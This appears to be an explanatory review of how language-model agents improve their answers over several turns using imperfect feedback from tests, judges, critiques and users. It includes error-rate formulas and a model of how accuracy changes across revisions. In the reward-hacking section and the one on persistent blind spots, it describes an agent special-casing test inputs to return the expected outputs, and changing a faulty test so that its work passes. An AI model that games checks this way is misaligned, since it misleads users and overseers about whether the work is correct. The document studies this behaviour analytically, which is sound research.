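# How language-model agents learn from imperfect proxy feedback over several turns

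## The interaction loop and its parts

A language-model agent is a language model that acts, observes the result and acts again. It may write a program and run it, or draft a letter and read comments on the draft. Many agents repeat this loop to improve their work, stopping after a fixed number of attempts or when the feedback is favourable. The feedback is usually a proxy for what the user wants. For example, a user wants a program to work on every input, but nobody can try every input, so the agent gets the results of a few tests instead. Proxy feedback is faster and easier to get than a complete check, but it is sometimes wrong.

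The loop took its present form in 2023, with models that newer ones have since replaced. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it, with no further training. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) ran the model's programs and gave it the results, along with its own explanation of the code. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory. After a failed trial, the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong and read it before the next trial.

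### One task, two turns

Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The user supplies three tests: [3, 1, 2] should return 2, [5] should return 5, and [7, 9, 8, 1, 4] should return 7.

The agent's first attempt returns the middle number in the list without sorting the list first. It fails two of the three tests, returning 1 instead of 2 on the first list and 8 instead of 7 on the third. The agent reads these results, adds a line that sorts the list, and resubmits the function, which now passes all three tests. The agent's rule is to stop once all the tests pass, so it hands the function to the user.

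The function is still wrong. Given 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3, but the median is 2.5. None of the tests used a list of even length, so the feedback didn't reveal this error.

An attempt and the feedback on it make up one *turn*, so the agent took two turns. *Ground truth* is whether the answer meets the goal, which here means whether the function gives the median of every list. *Proxy feedback* is any signal used in place of ground truth. A *check* is a procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an answer; research papers often call it a verifier. The three tests form a check. A second language model that read and rated the function would also be a check, and a language model in that role is called a *judge*. A *critique* is written feedback about what is wrong with an answer and possibly how to fix it, such as "Sort the list first", rather than just a count of failed tests.

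An agent can also judge and criticise its own work, as in the loop that Madaan and colleagues built. On mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and the loop raised its accuracy only from 74.8% to 75.0%. The gain exceeded five percentage points when an outside source could identify the wrong answers.

A check can wrongly accept an incorrect answer (a *false approval*), as it did with the median function on its second turn, or wrongly reject a correct one (a *false rejection*). If one of the tests had compared printed text, a correct function that returned "2.0" would have failed against an expected "2", and the agent would have looked for a fault that did not exist. Shinn and colleagues preferred false rejections for their own system because the agent may still work out that the test is at fault and keep its program, whereas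 after a false approval it submits too early.

This also happens in practice. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) describes a loop that stopped when an answer passed the public tests, after which separate final tests graded the answer. Among first answers that passed the public tests, 17 of 54 from one model and 9 of 49 from another failed the final ones. The loop had already stopped, so the models got no second attempt at these 26 answers. Researchers use tests that the agent never sees, called *hidden tests*, to estimate ground truth, though these can miss cases too.

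### The two error rates

A check accepts a right answer with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes checks by the same two rates. The rate of false rejection is 1 − *t*, and a perfect check has *t* = 1 and *f* = 0. If *t* equals *f*, acceptance carries no information about whether the answer is right, even if *t* is high.

Neither rate is what a user most wants to know, which is the chance that an accepted answer is right. That also depends on how often the agent is right in the first place. If a share *p* of its answers is right, then

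P(right, given acceptance) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a check accepts 90% of right answers (*t* = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.2). On tasks where the agent is right half the time, 82% of the accepted answers are right. On harder tasks, where the agent is right one time in ten, that share drops to 33%, even though the check's error rates are the same.

Published error rates do not always use the same denominator. Shinn and colleagues reported "false positive" rates of 16.3% on one set of Python problems and 1.4% on another, but these are the shares of *passing* programs that were wrong, whereas *f* is the share of wrong programs that passed. Readers can calculate both rates when a paper gives counts. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, the public tests accepted 69 of the first model's answers across all recorded attempts, 25 of them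 wrong, and rejected 39, all of them wrong. So 36% of the accepted answers were wrong, while *f* was 25 out of 64, or 39%. For the second model, the two figures were 18% and 16%. The public tests rejected no right answers from either model, so the measured *t* is 1. But the models gave only 44 and 51 right answers, so the tests could easily have a low rate of false rejection that did not show up.

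Both rates are averages and can differ from task to task. Iyengar stresses that the mistakes of real checks are correlated, so a judge that accepts a wrong answer once will tend to accept it again.

### The loop as a decision process

Write x for the task, yₙ for the answer on turn n, and oₙ for the feedback on that answer. Before turn n the agent has the history

hₙ = (x, y₁, o₁, …, yₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁).

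The agent draws its next answer from its *policy*, a probability distribution over possible answers given hₙ. The answer earns a true reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Instead of r, the agent sees oₙ, which may be a score, an error message, a critique or a bare verdict v, with v = 1 for acceptance and v = 0 for rejection. The probability that v = 1 is *t* when r = 1 and *f* when r = 0. A stopping rule either ends the loop or allows another turn, based on the history.

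This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, because the agent can't see part of the situation. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the term to text games, where an agent types "go south" and reads that it is now in front of a garden. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a conversation between two models. The hidden part is the solution to a problem or the output of private tests. A teacher model has access to it and gives hints, while the student model has only the conversation. The loop ends when the student's answer is correct or the turns run out. Most deployed agents can't use this stopping rule because it requires the ground truth.

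Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* that an agent cannot learn to raise a reward it never sees if its feedback has no connection with that reward. When there is a connection, the difficulty of learning depends heavily on what the feedback contains. For a solution of L steps with S candidates for each step, their bound on the difficulty grows as S to the power L if the feedback shows only whether the whole solution is right. The bound falls to S times L if the feedback identifies the first wrong step, and to L if it corrects that step. With four steps and ten candidates for each, the three bounds are 10,000, 40 and 4, up to constant factors.

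These results depend on the assumption that the feedback is unbiased. The feedback may be noisy, but on average the true account of the task must fit it at least as well as any false account. A critic that keeps blaming the wrong line of a program violates this assumption, and in that case a detailed critique may be worse than a verdict alone.

### Where the agent keeps a lesson

In the median example, the lesson that the list needs sorting is in the conversation, which the model reads before each attempt. An agent can also keep lessons in notes, or training can put them into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) compares these three places by cost and permanence.

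The conversation is the quickest to use, but it is also the first to be lost. Its length is strictly limited, and models use some parts of very long texts better than others. Summarising an old conversation to save space can drop the reason for a decision, and the agent may then undo that decision by accident.

Notes remain available after the conversation ends. They are easy to write and people can read them, but a note only helps if the agent retrieves it at the right moment, and out-of-date notes pile up. Even so, in *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent running on Mistral Large that kept notes from verdicts on its work and from later corrections succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version that only looked things up in a fixed store of documents. The notes remained useful when a different model used them, and no weights were changed.

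Changing the weights takes the most resources and gives the most stable recall. The lesson then carries into every later conversation with that model, without anyone having to look it up.

An agent can carry false lessons into later tasks by the same routes. Suppose its median function is wrong but passes all the tests, and the agent saves the function with a note that it passed. The false approval would otherwise have spoiled one answer, but now it spoils every later task for which the agent retrieves the note. *Continual Learning in Transition* warns of this sort of feedback loop, in which an agent writes an error into its memory and then builds on it.

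### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training that makes a model's highly rewarded outputs more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method compares several of the model's answers to one question. A check gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four median functions and one passes the tests. The average reward is 0.25, so the accepted function has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. The update raises the probability of the accepted function, giving the same credit to every token (word fragment) in it, and lowers the probability of the rest. If all four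 functions pass, or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The calculation doesn't use ground truth, so if the accepted function is the one that fails on lists of even length, training still makes it more likely. As Gupta and Joshi observe in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the method amplifies whatever the check accepts, including false approvals.

### Reward hacking and random error

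*Reward hacking* is raising the proxy score while the true quality stays flat or falls. In the median example, the agent would have been reward hacking if it had written a function that checked for the three test lists and returned the expected number for each. Instead, its second attempt was better than its first, since it worked on all lists of odd length. The tests just didn't show that it was unfinished. Training can instil reward hacking, but it can also arise within a conversation, with no change to the weights.

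Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some two policies in opposite orders. Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues showed that almost any proxy is hackable when every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random. The exceptions are trivial, such as a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

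That standard is demanding, and it covers proxies that would cause no trouble in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from ordinary behaviour, represented by a "base policy". A reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward under that policy. For example, average traffic speed correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks the correlation and leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. This definition is narrower than the working definition above because it excludes cases where the true reward merely stays flat. It fits a common pattern in training, where both rewards rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses as the proxy keeps rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects this pattern with Goodhart's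 law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A proxy can be wrong often without being hackable. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random from systematic error. Random error depends only on whether the answer is right. If a check accepts one wrong answer in ten by chance, no way of writing a wrong program makes it more likely to pass. Systematic error depends on what the output contains. For example, if the tests for a median function use only lists of odd length, they will accept every function that sorts the list and takes the middle element, and a model can learn to write such functions.

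Random error still does harm in a loop that stops at the first acceptance. With *f* = 0.1 and independent errors, the check has a 65% chance of accepting at least one of ten wrong answers, and the agent then submits that answer. But the agent has not learned to cause these chance acceptances, and *f* stays at 0.1 throughout training. Under systematic error, *f* can rise during training as the model produces more of the wrong answers that the check accepts, so a rate measured on its early outputs may be far too low for its later ones.

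## Sources of feedback and the errors each makes

The error rates *t* and *f* depend heavily on where the feedback comes from. Tests written by programmers mostly err by passing incorrect code, while tests written by a language model often check for the wrong output. A judge may be lenient on one question and strict on another, and users leave many mistakes unmentioned.

### Human-written tests

The agent gets a pass or fail for each test, often with the input, expected and actual outputs, and any error message. Programmers usually know what the output should be, so the main weakness of their tests is false approval, as in the median example.

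Larger test suites give a rough estimate of how often smaller ones accept wrong programs. MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, has three example tests per problem, and an enlarged version called MBPP+ has about 35 times as many. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, ran both suites on programs written by GPT-4o. Of these programs, 91.5% passed the original tests, but only 76.5% passed the enlarged suite. If the enlarged suite is right, the original tests accepted 64% of the wrong programs. The same calculation gives 35% on HumanEval, a similar set of problems.

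Even so, these tests are useful feedback. When the models received details of each failure from the benchmarks' own tests, two rounds of revision raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MBPP+ from 76.5% to 83.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 77.0% to 86.0%.

Programmers can also write checks for the outcome of a conversation. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, compares the final state of a database with the expected state. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in 165 of these tasks. They considered 70.6% of the failed runs successful, and 33% of the passing runs unsuccessful or only partly successful. These figures are not error rates for the check, because participants can overlook a wrong entry and the benchmark has some known faults. But part of the disagreement comes from the check. It may reject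 a valid solution that differs from the expected one, and it gives the same pass for completing a task as for correctly refusing one.

### Tests the agent writes itself

Most tasks come without a full set of tests, so agents often write their own. The agent has to choose the inputs and work out the expected outputs.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agents worked through a command line and could choose whether to write tests. An issue counted as solved if the agent's fix passed the benchmark's own tests. GPT-5.2 wrote test files in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

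This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the tests, because the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 may simply be the better programmer, and it might have solved even more issues with tests. The count also leaves out the project's existing tests and any quick checks typed at the command line. Comparing runs of a single model doesn't isolate the tests' effect either. Across all the models, agents that wrote tests ran them more often on the issues they failed to solve (6.45 times, against 4.82 on solved issues), perhaps because difficult issues need more testing.

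Changing the prompt gives a fairer comparison, since the model and the issues stay the same.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks where the agent changed its behaviour as asked | Change in issues solved, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | −5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | −13 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | −9 |

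None of these differences is statistically significant, which makes a large benefit from the extra test files unlikely for these models. A moderate benefit is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Chen, Peng and colleagues also ran each issue only once under each prompt, and some software versions differed. GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues under each prompt, but 27 of the issues it solved under each were not solved under the other. The effect on token use was clearer, with Kimi K2 Thinking using 49% fewer input tokens when told not to write tests.

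Many of the test files contained more statements that print a value than assertions, which fail if a condition does not hold. On issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and 5 assertions on average. A print statement only shows a value, so the agent still has to decide whether the value is right.

### Wrong tests on easy and hard problems

A single wrong expected output in an agent-written test suite can cause it to reject correct code. Chen, Tao and colleagues asked four models to write ten tests per problem from the problem description. On HumanEval, 89.8% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were right, but only 59.1% of its test suites had no errors. If the errors were independent, only about 34% of ten-test suites would have none, so the errors must be concentrated in some of the suites.

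In the next step, *self-debugging*, the model runs its program on these tests and revises it if any test fails. The table below shows how GPT-4o's first programs for LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, did on the tests it wrote. The error rates are ratios of shares reported in the paper.

| Difficulty | Programs that were right | Right programs that failed the tests | Wrong programs that passed | Rejections that were mistaken |
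|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89% | 63% | 18% | 87% |
| Medium | 33% | 85% | 3% | 30% |
| Hard | 6% | 100% | 3% | 6% |

The tests rejected most correct programs at every level of difficulty. On easy problems, nearly all the programs were correct, so most rejections led the model to try to fix a working program. On harder problems, most programs were wrong, so rejections were usually justified even though the tests were no better.

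The revision results only partly follow this pattern. When the feedback was only pass or fail, one revision raised GPT-4o's accuracy on medium problems from 33.1% to 41.1% and barely changed its accuracy on easy problems. When the feedback also included details of the failed test, its accuracy on easy problems fell from 89.3% to 85.5%. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on easy problems fell from 72.3% to 56.6% with the same detailed feedback. On hard problems, one revision changed accuracy by less than three percentage points for all four models.

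Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried leaving out the verdict and the expected output. The model instead saw how the program's variables changed during the run and had to judge from this whether the program was right. GPT-4o's accuracy on MBPP+ rose from 76.5% to 79.1% over two rounds. Averaged over three benchmarks, this method did better than test verdicts for all four models, but the gains were small, and on LiveCodeBench GPT-4o did worse with it (47.6%) than with bare verdicts (49.1%).

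### How errors in code spread to its tests

In those experiments, the models wrote their tests from the problem description. A model that has already written the program may copy the program's errors into the tests, which will then fail to catch them.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how a model's own faulty code affects the tests it writes, using five models and three sets of Python problems. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and the researchers kept the faulty program whose fault was hardest to detect, if any were faulty. The model then wrote tests, either in a conversation that contained the faulty program or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written from the description alone detected about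 25% of the faults, while those written after the faulty program detected about 14%.

When a language model writes tests for its own faulty program, that program is part of the text on which it bases each word. Suppose a model has written a median function that sorts a list and returns the middle element. To test the function on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the model needs an expected output. If it follows its own code, it gets 3, although the correct median is 2.5. The faulty function then passes the test, even though the test uses a list of even length, which is the case the function gets wrong.

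Other measurements by Konstantinou and colleagues fit this explanation. Tests written from the description alone detected more faults than the other tests, even though they often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently. Neither the number of tests nor the share of code they ran accounted for the gap. The difference therefore probably lies in the expected outputs, although the researchers did not grade these directly.

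Giving the model the description alongside the code helped little, and detection was still 13.2 percentage points lower than with the description alone. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or a review of the finished tests, the gap was 13.4 points. The review prompt led Claude Haiku 4.5 to write 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but they still detected fewer faults.

Writing the tests first avoids some of this copying, but 25% is a low rate, even for faults chosen to be difficult. Better inputs alone would not fix this. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-written test suites detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the model had inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour.

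### Judges and rubrics

A judge reads the task and the answer, sometimes with a *rubric* (a list of criteria to score), and returns a verdict, an overall score, or a score for each criterion. Judges can assess work that is hard to test with a program, but their leniency can vary from one criterion to the next. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same survey their human participants had answered. On scales with three to five options, it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Because these errors run in opposite directions, they would partly cancel out in a total score.

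In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) use models to judge conversations in which an agent calls tools, without building a real database for the tools to act on. Such databases take a lot of work to build. AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps, needed about 60,000 lines of code for its engine alone. Their method, *proxy state-based evaluation*, instead starts from a written scenario that specifies the user's goal, the facts the user knows, the account's initial state and expected final state, and how the agent should behave.

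Suppose a user has a balance of $450 and wants to add $100. One model simulates the user and others simulate the tools. When the agent calls a tool to add the money, the simulated tool reports that the transfer succeeded. Another model, the state tracker, then reads the whole conversation and infers that a real database would now show $550. Later tool calls read from this inferred state. When the conversation ends, a judge compares the final state and the agent's messages with the scenario. It decides whether the agent reached the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the user was at fault. A second judge looks for facts that the simulated user or tools made up.

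Chuang and colleagues report that the judges agree with humans more than 90% of the time, based on 50 conversations that two experts labelled independently. The experts and the judge all agreed on 94.7% of the labels for made-up facts, both for the user and for the tools. They agreed on 82.7% of the labels for whether the agent reached the goal, the most important label. The average of the three figures is 90.7%. Some of the disagreement may be between the two experts, so the judge's error rate on the goal label could be lower than 17.3%. But with only 50 conversations, the sampling error is about ten percentage points in either direction.

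Agreement is also a poor measure of *f*. The judge scored 86% of GPT-5's conversations as reaching the goal. If that rate is correct, a judge that approved every conversation would be right 86% of the time, despite having *f* = 1. The experts also had no real database to consult. Their agreement supports the judge's reading of a simulated conversation, but real tools might have behaved differently.

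The method looks more reliable for ranking agents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the goal completion rates of five agents fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, but the agents' ranking did not change. An agent in a loop needs feedback on whether a particular answer is right, which a stable ranking does not provide. The same concern applies when developers use the verdicts as training rewards.

Simulated tools also make errors. In *SynthTools* (2025), a tool simulator responded correctly to 94% of test calls. Of its mistakes, 58.3% rejected a valid call and 10% accepted an invalid one. The developers considered this balance favourable because a false rejection led to another try, whereas a false approval would have gone into their data unnoticed.

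### Written critiques

A critique can be wrong even when its verdict is right. It may correctly reject an answer and then blame the wrong part.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had models play students with a particular misconception and gave them feedback that addressed it, addressed a different one, or was generic. In one example of misdirected feedback, the student had answered x = 13 to the equation |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution. The feedback did not mention that absolute values cannot be negative, but the model gave this as its reason for changing the answer. Stronger models switched to the right answer in most cases with all three kinds of feedback, apparently because they solved the problem again from scratch. A successful revision is therefore weak evidence that the critique was correct.

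Misleading details did more damage in the self-debugging experiments by Chen, Tao and colleagues. One likely reason is that most of the programs rejected on easy problems were correct, and reconsidering those could only do harm. The students' answers were wrong to begin with, so any prompt to reconsider could help.

False approval is a particular risk when the same model writes both the answer and the critique, as ChatGPT did in the mathematics experiment by Madaan and colleagues.

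### Real users

Users see the agent's answer and often try it out, then reply in their own words or leave. *PersonaForge* (2026) searched real sessions for phrases that signal a correction and found them in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions. About 7,000 of the corrections concerned lost context, such as forgetting an earlier request, and only 316 concerned made-up facts. Agents may have made up few facts, but users may also have missed many made-up facts, which are much harder to notice than a forgotten request.

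*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) provides the closest measurement of how often users let wrong statements pass. It uses real chatbot conversations in which the assistant explicitly agreed with a user's claim. Among users who replied, 12% pushed back when a judge model considered the claim incorrect, and 7% did when it considered the claim correct. If a reply without pushback counts as acceptance, *t* is 0.93 and *f* is 0.88, so acceptance by these users carries very little information about whether a claim is correct.

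These users had made the claims themselves, so they had little reason to object when the assistant agreed. They were more critical when it challenged them. 24% pushed back when the judge model rated the challenge incorrect, and 19% did when it rated the challenge correct. Their reactions depended more on whether the assistant agreed with them than on whether it was right.

### Simulated users

Real users are slow and expensive to recruit, so many researchers simulate them with a language model. The model receives a goal, some background facts and the conversation so far, and writes the user's next message. Researchers often find simulated users too agreeable, but Huang's results are more mixed. A simulator running on a GPT model objected to 58% of the endorsements of incorrect claims, even though it was playing the person who had made the claim. Real users objected to 12%. The simulator also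 objected to 16% of the endorsements of correct claims.

This analysis was exploratory, and the judge model came from the same family as the simulator, so both may be wrong about the same facts. Simulators also differ in how often they push back. One running on Claude Haiku 4.5 did so after only 7% of all endorsements, about as rarely as real users did.

Simulated users can also make a task too easy without approving anything wrong. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested an agent that succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The database check still decided which runs succeeded, but the simulators gave more information at the start and complained less than people did. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), users caused 62.2% of the failures with people but only 40.0% with simulators, which suggests that simulators follow instructions more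 exactly.

A simulator may break its own instructions and help the agent reach a correct final state. *ARGUS* (2026) found that many conversations with such errors still passed the check for task success, with a "false positive rate" of up to 64.7% for one weak simulator.

Simulators do better on narrower tasks. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which agents ask users for help, reviewers found only 4 incorrect replies among 312 from the simulated user. *TellOnce* (2026) compared a simulator with five AI researchers at 790 points in their work with coding agents. Where the researcher had made no correction, the simulator also made none 94% of the time. These simulators had to answer questions from known facts or reproduce one person's preferences, which is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar answer is right.

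Developers may not notice when a simulator is too permissive. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, instructed simulated users to approve work with errors or missing requirements. They then applied four existing methods for evaluating simulators. Some overall scores were higher for these permissive users than for the normal ones.

### Random errors and persistent blind spots

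A check that errs at random may accept a wrong answer on one turn and reject it on the next. The tests in the median example instead err consistently, accepting the faulty function every time they run.

The difference matters when a check looks at the same answer more than once. Let f(y) be the probability that it accepts a particular wrong answer y, so that *f* is the average of f(y) over all wrong answers. If chance affects each reading separately, the probability that the check accepts a wrong answer twice is

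*f*² + Var(f(y)),

where the variance measures how much the chance of acceptance differs from one wrong answer to another. Suppose *f* = 0.2. If every wrong answer has the same 20% chance, the variance is zero and the check accepts a wrong answer twice only 4% of the time. If the check always accepts one wrong answer in five and always rejects the others, the variance is 0.16 and the probability stays at 20%, however many times the check runs. Most real judges probably fall somewhere in between. Adding a second judge helps only to the extent that it rejects wrong answers that the first one accepts.

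False rejections can persist too. If a test expects the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 to be 3, it rejects every correct function on every turn. The agent can pass only by making its function wrong or by changing the test.

A fault that tests miss can go undetected well beyond one conversation. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) inserted faults into 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. A model then wrote tests for the faulty code and revised each one for up to six turns to make it pass. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Ordinary test-writing tools would have discarded even the tests that revealed the fault, because they keep only tests that pass on the current code.

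After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their faults. The researchers had chosen faults that the developers' own tests missed at first. When they combined faults from many changes, those tests caught only 14% to 30% of them. If someone corrects a fault that a model-written test enforces, the test fails, and an agent that trusts the test may put the fault back.

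## How accuracy changes over repeated revisions

A revision can correct a wrong answer or make a right answer wrong. Accuracy after many turns depends on how often each happens, and a model with only these two rates predicts it.

### The two-rate model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the model. The *retention rate* R is the probability that a right answer is still right after one more turn. The *repair rate* C is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. Write A(0) for the accuracy of the first answers and A(n) for the accuracy after n revisions. The right answers after revision n are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and got mended:

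A(n) = R · A(n−1) + C · (1 − A(n−1)).

Accuracy stops changing when the agent spoils as many answers as it mends, so that A(1 − R) = (1 − A)C. Solving for A gives the limit

A\* = C / (1 − R + C).

Subtracting A\* from both sides of the first equation shows that each revision multiplies the distance to the limit by R − C. After n revisions,

A(n) = A\* − (R − C)ⁿ · (A\* − A(0)).

R − C is normally between 0 and 1, because an agent is more likely to end a turn with a right answer if it began with one. Accuracy therefore approaches A\* from any starting point, and does so faster when R − C is smaller. About 35% of the original distance from A\* remains after ten revisions if R − C is 0.9, but less than 1% remains after three if it is 0.2. If the agent never changes a right answer to a wrong one (R = 1), accuracy approaches 100%, as it would with unlimited independent attempts and a perfect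 check for selecting among them.

The starting accuracy does not affect the limit, but it determines whether accuracy rises or falls as it approaches that limit. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates over a single revision, with no outside feedback, for 29 open-weight models. The table shows two of the results, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). The last row applies the formula for A\* to Zhang's counts.

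| | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Retention rate | 80.9% | 94.6% |
| Repair rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Accuracy after one revision | 43.0% | 88.2% |
| Predicted limit | 64.6% | 86.5% |

The larger model changed right answers to wrong ones much less often than the smaller model and corrected wrong answers at the same rate, yet its accuracy fell. It started with about eight right answers for every wrong one, so it lost more right answers than it gained through corrections.

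Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, turn this into a rule that an agent should revise only while C / (1 − R) is greater than A / (1 − A), where C is the rate at which it repairs wrong answers, 1 − R is the rate at which it damages right ones, and A is its accuracy. The requirement becomes severe for accurate agents. Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that the repair rate must exceed three times the damage rate at 75% accuracy, and 19 times at 95%. An agent that is right 95% of the time and damages more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

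Some measured repairs may be grading artefacts. A grading program has to extract the final answer from the model's text, and if the first attempt has an unusual format, the program marks it wrong. A revision that only tidies the format then counts as a repair. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) argues that such artefacts dominate the apparent effects of self-correction in small and mid-sized models, whether it seems to help or hurt. Llama 3.1 8B's starting accuracy of 17.4% is low enough to suggest that some of its measured repairs were artefacts of this kind.

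### How Yang and colleagues tested it

Yang and colleagues used eight models and eight datasets covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge. They estimated A(0), R and C from a single revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the measured accuracy. When they set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy to different values between 0% and 100%, the model reached the same final accuracy each time. The prompt "Are you sure?" lowered the model's accuracy limit on GSM8K to below its starting accuracy, so its accuracy fell with further rounds.

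These results support the model under narrow conditions. Yang and colleagues tested only some of the 64 possible pairings of language model and dataset. The agent received no outside feedback, only the question again with its last answer. All eight language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and several with 7 to 9 billion parameters, are now old.

### Adding an imperfect check

The following calculation extends the two-rate model to an agent with a check. It is an illustration with chosen numbers, not an experimental result. The check accepts right answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*, as before, and makes its errors afresh each turn. The agent revises only after a rejection. Let k be the chance that a right answer stays right when the agent revises it after a false rejection, and m the chance that the agent mends a wrong answer after a justified one.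 Then

R = *t* + (1 − *t*)k and C = (1 − *f*)m.

A right answer stays right unless the check rejects it and the revision makes it wrong. A wrong answer becomes right only if the check rejects it and the revision corrects it. As an example, suppose k = 0.6, m = 0.3 and the starting accuracy is 50%.

| | *t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.2 | *t* = *f* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Retention rate R | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Repair rate C | 0.24 | 0.12 |
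| Accuracy after one revision | 60% | 48% |
| Accuracy after two revisions | 67.2% | 46.6% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 42.9% |

If an agent starts with 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones on 100 tasks, the check with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2 rejects 5 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. When the agent revises these, it makes 2 right answers wrong and corrects 12 wrong ones, for a net gain of 10 right answers. The check with *t* = *f* = 0.6 rejects 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The agent then makes 8 right answers wrong and corrects 6 wrong ones, for a net loss of 2.

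The limit depends on two ratios. In the long run, the number of right answers for each wrong one is

C / (1 − R) = [(1 − *f*) / (1 − *t*)] × [m / (1 − k)].

The first ratio is the rate at which the check rejects wrong answers divided by the rate at which it rejects right ones. The second is the agent's chance of correcting a wrong answer divided by its chance of making a right answer wrong. Here the second ratio is 0.75, so revising every answer without a check would eventually leave three right answers for every four wrong ones. The better check rejects wrong answers eight times as often as right ones, which raises the result to six right answers for every wrong one. When *t* = *f*, the first ratio is 1, and the agent eventually reaches the same accuracy as it would by revising every answer, but more slowly.

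More turns therefore raise accuracy in one case and lower it in the other because the limits lie on opposite sides of 50%. Different starting accuracies could reverse these effects. An agent starting at 30% would improve with the uninformative check, and one starting at 95% would drop to 92.4% after one revision with the better check.

The calculation also assumes that the check keeps examining answers it has already accepted. If the loop stops at the first acceptance, as in the median example, the better check gives a final accuracy of only 75.7%, because the agent never revises a wrong answer that the check has accepted.

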